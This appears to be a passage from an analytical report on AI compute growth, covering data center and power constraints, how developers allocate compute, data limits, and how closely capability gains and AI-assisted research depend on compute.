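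SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by leaving out projects without firm plans. Between roughly December 2025 and June 2026, its forecast of the capacity that North American cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for space that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5 percent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. It had also identified delays, including at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, where weather and construction problems delayed capacity the company had promised for 2025.

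Projects already under construction can slip too. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* covers a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, that large projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would open more than three months late. The companies denied any delays. Slips of a few months would fit what happened to Epoch AI's five gigawatt sites, and would contradict SemiAnalysis's annual totals only if many projects moved into 2027.

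In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated Sightline's February figures, a count of 777 projects with 5 gigawatts under construction, but attributed them to a firm called Currence. By October, according to Bryant, Currence found that half of the large projects announced for the year had not broken ground. Because construction typically takes a year or more, almost none of those could open in 2026.

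The amount of data center capacity that opens each year is a better guide to AI's growth than the share that is late, but estimates disagree on whether that amount is rising. SynMax expected about 10 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2026, slightly less than in 2025, after companies had at first claimed more than 30. Sightline expected 2026 to exceed 2025, and SemiAnalysis saw deliveries accelerating. If SynMax is right, the computing capacity added each year could grow only if chips improve or AI takes a larger share of new data centers.

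### Whether chips or power set the pace

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he had asked cloud companies whether they had enough power for the chips they wanted. They replied that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and found no problem so far, according to the transcript Stratechery quotes.

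By October, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded nearly the opposite, writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them," as Bryant reported. They estimated that through 2028, US data center developers would have about a third less power than they needed to run the chips the analysts expected companies to sell.

The two claims cover different companies and periods. Wei was describing the current needs of large cloud companies that had secured power early. Those companies also had a reason to play down other shortages, since they wanted TSMC to build more fabs. Morgan Stanley compared power with expected chip sales for the whole US industry over several years. First-time developers account for almost half of the planned US capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites. These newcomers can be short of power while established companies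 are short of chips.

Power could easily become scarcer than chips for projects due in 2027 and 2028, because TSMC expects a noticeable increase in chip supply in 2027, while GE Vernova's turbine backlog runs into 2031. But the evidence from 2026 does not show that this had already happened across the industry. Packaging was still limiting chip supply in July. Amazon and probably others order servers only a few months before a site opens, so widespread delays should lead them to postpone orders, which would slow Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue was still more than doubling year over year in November.

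A power shortage of the size Morgan Stanley expects would have a moderate effect if it did not keep growing. Suppose it left the installed stock a third smaller than chip supply would allow. To catch up, the stock would have to grow 1.5-fold. At 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of the computing power of chips sold, this would take

ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.44 years

or a little over five months. Developers could reduce the loss by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more per watt, as BloombergNEF suggests. If the shortage kept growing, however, the stock could grow only as fast as the power supply and chip efficiency together allowed. With efficiency improving 1.4 times a year, keeping up growth of 2.5 times would require the power supply for AI to grow about 1.8 times a year.

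If chips are the constraint, finished buildings with power will stand partly empty. Companies will instead store chips or delay orders if power is the constraint, and the time between a chip's sale and its first use will grow beyond the six weeks to six months that Epoch AI assumes. Comparing the power needs of all the chips sold with the capacity of all operating data centers would show directly which constraint applies. That requires a nearly complete list of data centers, and in September Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

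## How much room AI developers have left in their own compute and data

A developer waiting for chips or power can still make its next training run larger by giving it a bigger fraction of existing compute (*f* in the identity for the largest run) or letting it continue for longer (*T*). The developer can also change the training data, since public text is limited and models can learn from practicing tasks as well as from text.

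### How developers divide their compute

R&D compute covers both experiments and training, while inference compute serves users. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two, and more had gone to R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI. For three other companies, Epoch AI compiled spending figures:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
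| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference cost from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40 percent.

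AI developers spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, data generation and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final training runs for released models at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Because experiments leave chips idle more often, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of spending.

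If final training runs also took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about 5 percent of its total compute. That is a yearly average, and a single run can take a much larger share while it lasts. For example, a run that occupies 20 percent of a developer's chips for three months uses 5 percent of its compute for the year.

Suppose the developer raises that 20 percent to 60 percent. The run triples in size without a single new chip. If the largest runs normally grow 4.5 times a year, tripling is worth

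ln 3 / ln 4.5 = 0.73 years

or about nine months of growth. The developer can't do it again, because another tripling would take 180 percent of its chips.

Edelman and Ho were referring to this reserve when they wrote, for Epoch AI, that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after total compute slowed. They estimated that OpenAI's total compute grows 2.2 times a year, so training's share would have to grow 5/2.2, or about 2.3, times a year. Starting from 20 percent, it would reach 60 percent in 16 months. But their estimate is of the compute's dollar value. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, physical compute grows about 3.1 times a year and the reserve lasts 27 months. At the fourfold growth OpenAI achieved in 2025, it would last nearly five years. The reserve therefore runs out sooner when total compute grows more slowly, which is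 also when developers most need it.

Developers have not used much of this reserve, and OpenAI's split moved the other way in 2025. One reason is that taking chips away from customers would cost a developer revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in demand for tokens at about ten times a year and growth in the world's capacity to serve them at three to four times.

Experiments need more compute too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers are running more of them with the help of coding agents. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in proportion, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

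(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples effective research labor, an extra unit of R&D compute becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as productive. Much of that extra value comes from experiments, so a developer may prefer to keep its largest training run small.

### How much longer training runs can get

The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares the compute used to train leading language models since 2020 with what the same hardware could have done in a full year. The compute actually used grew 4.8 times a year, while the compute possible in a one-year run grew 3.2 times a year. The two trends would meet in March 2029, when the typical leading run would last a year.

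The date is uncertain. Only 19 of the 42 models had a known training time, and Epoch AI gives two different 90 percent intervals, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. It also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, although its growth rates imply closer to a quarter (ln 1.5 / ln 4.8 = 0.26).

Epoch AI treats a year as the practical limit, and a simple calculation shows why very long runs don't pay. Suppose that the hardware and methods available for a new run improve at a combined rate *g*, that a run keeps whatever it started with, and that the developer has a fixed release date. Starting earlier gives more training time but means using older equipment and methods. The result is proportional to

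T × e^(−*g*T)

which is greatest when T = 1/*g*. If chips improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms double in efficiency every six months, *g* is 1.72 and the best length is seven months. If the budget for each new training system also grows 2.35 times a year, as Nesov estimated, the best length falls below five months. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario likewise gives a limit of six months. Competition to release new products may shorten runs further.

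Extrapolating Epoch AI's trend back from March 2029 suggests that leading training runs in late 2026 last about five months. Extending them to a year would multiply their compute by about 2.4, the same increase as seven months of growth at 4.5 times a year. But by the calculation above, developers may already be close to the best length and have little reason to make runs longer.

If budgets stopped growing and algorithms doubled in efficiency only once a year, *g* would fall to about 1.03 and the best length for a training run would rise to nearly a year. Longer runs could offset part of a slowdown in construction, but only once. After that, if Epoch AI's trends held, growth in training compute would drop from 4.8 to 3.2 times a year, and each tenfold increase would take 24 months instead of 18, unless developers added hardware faster. They could build larger clusters or spread a run over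 several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

### The one-time growth of reinforcement learning

Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks such as math or programming problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, reinforcement learning generally used a small part of training compute, so a developer could multiply it many times without noticeably increasing its budget. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and released o3 roughly four months after the full version of o1.

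Josh You's 2025 analysis of reasoning models pointed out that such growth could not last. Once reinforcement learning took up a large part of a training budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget. You expected this to happen perhaps within a year. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If reinforcement learning begins at 1 percent of training compute, and the total grows 4.8 times a year, its share reaches one half after

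ln 50 / ln(1000/4.8) = 0.73 years

or about nine months. Adding as much reinforcement learning as pretraining also only doubles the total compute of a run, so a fiftyfold increase in the second stage takes just five or six months' worth of ordinary growth in training compute.

xAI reached that point early. In July 2025 it presented Grok 4 as a model that had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total at 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest known run on its list.

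Evidence on the models of 2026 is indirect, but it rules out that reinforcement learning compute kept growing at its early pace. If it had kept growing tenfold every four months from Grok 4's level, a model released in November 2026 would have needed about 2.5 × 10^30 operations for that stage alone. Colossus 2, which had 1.48 million H100-equivalents that month, would take about 27 years to perform them at peak speed. Further growth in reinforcement learning now has to come from larger training budgets or from cutting pretraining.

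Reinforcement learning may already take up more of developers' chip time than counts of operations suggest. For much of it, the model is writing out its attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give two ranges for how much less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, a reinforcement learning operation occupies a chip for about two or about seven times as long as a pretraining operation. If half of a model's training operations were reinforcement learning, they would then account for 70 to 88 percent of the chip time spent on training.

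That inefficiency leaves some room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. The same improvements should also reduce the compute needed for practice during training.

### How far public text goes

The stock of public text grows far more slowly than training compute. Nesov's essay on a slowdown after 2028 puts Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. Much of that is spam or duplicates. Qwen 3 and Llama 4, two openly available model families of 2025, used 36 to 40 trillion tokens for pretraining.

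Nesov argues that a change in model design has brought the limit closer. In a dense model, every parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in processing every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters each time. Sparse models learn more from a given amount of compute, but they need more text to do so. Let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and *r* the best ratio of tokens to active parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the compute C is 6ND. Since N = D/*r*,

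D = √(*r*C/6)

The text needed to train a model grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times as much text. Nesov puts the ratio of training tokens to active parameters at 40 for a dense model, based on measurements Meta made for Llama 3. The ratio is about three times higher when one parameter in eight is active, and six times higher when one in 32 is.

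| Pretraining run, in operations | Dense model | 1 in 8 active | 1 in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27, possible at Abilene in 2026 | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28, on a $140 billion system | 580 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov cites 2023 experiments in which training on the same data up to about five times worked nearly as well as having that much new data, and up to 15 times still helped somewhat. With 40 trillion good tokens, those limits allow 200 and 600 trillion tokens of training. For the sparsest design in the table, the formula then gives largest training runs of about 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 operations. If half of Grok 4's compute went to pretraining and pretraining compute grew 4.5 times a year from there, leading models would have passed the first limit in mid-2026 and would pass the second in late 2027. Developers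 could delay these dates by using less sparse models, but those would use compute somewhat less efficiently.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how far the repetition results apply. The experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspected that a 40-trillion-token dataset already contains many versions of the same content, such as explanations of one equation in different words, so repeating the whole dataset might add much less. Another replied that even a huge dataset mentions many things only a few times, so further examples of them would still teach the model something. In the 2023 experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset also worked better than training once on all of it, which suggests that developers could stretch their data by repeating the best text many times and the worst not at all.

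AI developers have already made most of the easy gains from public text. Those that have collected nearly all the good text on the web can still repeat or filter it, and they can also use private documents, audio and video. Video is plentiful, but models learn less easily from it because predicting an image is much harder than predicting a word.

### Making new data with compute

Developers can also have models write their own training data. A model trained on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse over successive generations, so the new data has to be better than what the model would normally write. One way to get better data is to have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a check. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so this method works well for mathematics and software. Practice environments extend it to longer tasks, such as fixing a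 fault in a large program. In much of science and business, a check would require a real experiment or customers' responses, which take time that more chips can't shorten.

The main cost is compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, against six for training on it. If a developer keeps one token in three, and the model writing the data is the same size as the one learning from it, generation takes as many operations as training:

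3 × 2ND = 6ND

Generation also uses chips less efficiently than training, so it would occupy them for longer. A smaller model could write the data with less compute, though perhaps not as well. Synthetic data therefore replaces a fixed stock of text with a supply that grows with compute, so the rest of this reserve depends on new chips and data centers. Generating data also helps explain why final training runs account for such a small part of R&D spending, since Denain and Wu count it among the other uses.

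Some new data comes from customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers report separately how much of the compute used to serve customers produces text that later goes into training. Companies that trail the leaders can also train on the leaders' output, while the leaders have no stronger model to copy from. Anthropic disclosed that one such company, MiniMax, had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude.

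### How an outsider could tell

Two of these reserves remain partly unused. Raising the share of a developer's compute used for one training run from 20 to 60 percent, and extending the run from five months to a year, would together make the run about seven times larger. That is equal to about 16 months of growth at 4.5 times a year. Neither change requires a new building or chip order, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a developer was making them.

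Financial filings can show the split between R&D and inference. Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would add to the evidence, and Anthropic's sale came in November 2026. Estimating the cost of a final run requires more detail. Denain and Wu could estimate it for MiniMax and Z.ai largely because both companies publish most of their models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that developers report how they allocate compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) noted that the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. Anthropic's first figures cover a single week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety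 work took about 6 percent of R&D compute and research led by AI about 12 percent. Neither figure measures how much went to the largest training run.

Evaluators with inside access can learn more but may not be free to publish what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

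Dean and Larsen describe a more regular system, in which each developer would log every job on its chips, with the time it ran and the GPU-hours it used, and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think the basic version would be too easy to evade if a developer had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. The summary would separate work that improves AI capabilities from other work, but it would not separate the largest run from experiments, since both improve capabilities. If developers also disclosed that run's GPU-hours and its start and end dates, outsiders could calculate its length and its share of compute. An error of 6 percent would not hide a change in that share from 20 to 60 percent.

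## How closely AI capabilities follow growth in compute

Once a developer gives its largest training run as many of its chips and as much time as is worthwhile, later runs can grow only as fast as new chips and data centers arrive. The effect of slower construction on AI progress then depends on how closely capabilities follow compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of capabilities.

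### A model of proportional growth

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months, and developers' compute also grew at a steady rate.

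Let Y be the time horizon, R the compute of the training run and A the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute is A × R. If the time horizon rises as a fixed power *b* of effective compute, then

g(Y) = *b* × [g(A) + g(R)]

Better algorithms come from research, and the only research input in the model is E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt = *k* × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *k*, β and λ are positive constants. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

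g(A) = *k* × E^λ / A^β

As algorithms improve, A^β rises, so the same experiments produce smaller percentage gains. Steady progress therefore requires E^λ to grow as fast as A^β, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A). If experimental and training compute both grow at a rate *g*, it follows that

g(Y) = *b* × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The time horizon therefore grows at a constant multiple of compute's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *b* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiple about 0.89. With those values, fourfold annual growth in compute would double the time horizon every 6.8 months, close to what METR measured, while twofold growth would double it every 13.6 months.

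Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the claim that *b* is constant. They compared models of different sizes within two openly available families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the training method within each family barely changes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation within the groups.

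The time horizon rose less steeply for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is inefficient for some sizes. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949, but some flattening remained, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the more disputed half of the model.

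One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halves, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins comes one year late, and one due three years after comes three years late.

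If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, AI reaches 50 percent reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

All these dates rest on the assumption that there is no software intelligence explosion. In the main model, extra researchers, whether human or AI, contribute nothing without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, using the 1.6-fold annual growth of OpenAI's staff. In that version, halving compute growth cut the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. It still leaves out AI labor, which can grow much faster than a company's staff.

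### Whether proportionality has held

The predicted delays can't be checked yet because they depend on a slowdown that was not expected until 2028. OpenAI's later plans fit the earlier part of the projection. Its power capacity would grow about 2.3 times a year, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Its compute would grow about 3.2 times a year if chips' computing performance per watt keeps increasing by a factor of 1.4 each year.

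Proportionality can be checked against recent progress, but METR's time horizon no longer helps much. While revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) noted that the latest models already succeeded at nearly all of them. In May, METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

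Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. The index has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so it should rise at a steady rate when compute grows by a constant factor each year. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in its assessment of research at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

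Growth in Anthropic's compute does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. Its compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025. If the speed of progress were strictly proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of compute, doubling that speed would require compute to grow by a factor of 5.7², or about 32, each year. In late 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and chips of a given speed were getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so its compute was probably growing between five- and sixfold a year.

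This comparison uses total compute, but the model's input is R&D compute, which may have grown faster. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to R&D compute. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning could also have temporarily boosted progress. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

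Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the tasks that agents complete inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

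Strict proportionality between capabilities and compute fits 2019 to 2025 but probably not 2026, when capabilities, at least on benchmarks, rose faster than expected from compute alone. Whether they would keep rising at this pace if compute growth slowed depends on where better algorithms come from.

### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. By one influential estimate, the gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that most of it appears only in large training runs. If the ideas behind the gain worked equally well at any scale, algorithms could keep improving without growth in compute.

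In a set of ablation experiments, researchers removed or replaced individual components of a model, such as the activation function, the optimizer and the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other innovations the researchers did not test, the total gain at small scale was still below a factor of 100.

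Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers (the design behind today's language models) at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 showed almost the same trend as a modern one, so those improvements help by about the same factor at every scale.

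Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a typical notable training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Source of progress | Gain in efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two gains that grow with scale account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Even if innovations that work at any scale explained the whole difference, the two scale-dependent gains would still account for 72 percent of the earlier estimate, again in logarithmic terms.

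When gains depend on scale, algorithms can appear to improve without anyone discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of transformer every year with 4.1 times more compute. The transformer's efficiency rises 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a transformer that lacks one later improvement. The 63 percent figure implies that the advantage over an LSTM grows as compute to the power of 0.35, so if the growth rate of compute halved, the apparent annual gain would fall to 28 percent.

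Slower growth in compute could also delay discoveries, because an idea that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Eth and Davidson's *r* measures the progress that research brings on fixed hardware. It would probably be well below one if most future progress also depended on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond the model sizes they trained, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 percent. The study covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, so it omits reasoning models, which by one estimate are equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, and newer work on reinforcement learning and agents.

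*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past progress favored large training runs but suggests another reason. Developers expected their compute to keep growing, so they had little incentive to look for algorithms that would make the most of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, they might look for such algorithms and find them.

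Academic groups and small companies have long had that incentive, yet the gains at small scale were under 100-fold in about a decade, which suggests that such algorithms are hard to find. But these groups had far less money and staff than the leading developers, and no AI agents to help them, so their record is weak evidence of what a large automated effort could achieve.

### Whether research labor can replace compute

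Agents could run more experiments, but they could also choose experiments better and so need fewer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a developer would use about 20 percent more compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more when σ is 0.5.

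The elasticity matters much more when AI multiplies the supply of labor. A standard formula for research effort F, with research compute K and labor L given equal weight, is

F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly one, this becomes √(K × L). The table shows how much research effort increases if compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 1 million times the labor |
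|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 250,000× |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below one, the two are complements, and adding labor alone can't raise research effort past a ceiling. There is no such ceiling if the elasticity is above one, which makes them substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per researcher, which gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, compute and labor are strong substitutes.

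Their alternative version assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones. What matters then is how many such tests the company can afford:

number of tests = *x* × (research compute / training compute)

The factor *x* reflects how well researchers can predict large results from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size test, *x* is 1,000. When research compute and the leading model's training compute both grow tenfold, the number of tests stays the same. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more tests.

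Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Later figures from Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, which would make research compute much larger than training compute. The error would not matter if it were constant, but both results could be distorted if the ratio changed over time. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation behind the −0.10 estimate, which helps explain why the equation fits so closely.

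Davidson responds to the compute bottleneck by arguing that small runs can often predict large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this amounts to a higher *x*, because AI researchers who predict better would get more useful tests from the same chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need, but that helps less if developers use the same algorithms to make their leading models more powerful, because a near-full-size test then takes as much compute as before. The dispute is therefore partly about how far *x* can rise. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a limit, because small tests can miss the ideas that matter most at large scale.

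Human work could also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, more efficient AI supplies more labor for the other tasks, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need a person. The model leaves out experimental compute, which the paper notes could hold back progress.

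### How much AI already contributes to research

OpenAI reported that by August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400, a fourfold rise in a few months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar rate of growth.

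Agents are much better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that required writing complex code for running models. In OpenAI's September figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

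In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, σ is one. By a rough calculation with that value, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace. If an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research labor by August would have been about four times what its staff alone supplied. The agents' failure rates show that an agent's day is worth less, but their use is growing so fast that effective labor could grow 6.7-fold a year for a time, though even that would not be enough if σ were well below one.

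AI labor also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running agents are not available for experiments. Experiments per researcher still reached a record in August, but OpenAI's total compute had also grown substantially. OpenAI says that compute limits progress and that this limit may become more important as agents remove others.

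OpenAI's researchers quickly reused most of the chips freed by a security restriction that month. In the week after the company limited work on its Astra model, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, although those may have been less valuable.

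METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck so far that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as before, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute. Anthropic said only that it might soon meet the threshold.

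METR's estimates allow a rough guess at how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. If Anthropic's earlier pace of progress is 1 and its current pace is 2, AI's research contributes 0.8 to the current pace and everything else contributes 1.2. If compute growth halved and only the other contributions fell in proportion, the pace would drop to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If AI's contribution also halved, because agents need chips and experiments too, the pace would drop to 1, which is about as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

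Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet improve research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the ECI to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is an average gain of about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the 9 percent average may understate the latest gains.

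### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a developer to give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents as the extra labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

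Doubling labor alone is probably too small a change to settle the matter. In the formula above, it raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and managers could hardly estimate their progress precisely enough to tell these gains apart. Ten times the labor multiplies research effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, a difference that an experiment could detect. Agents make such large increases practical. The teams would also have to check their best ideas in a large training run, since results from small models may not carry over.

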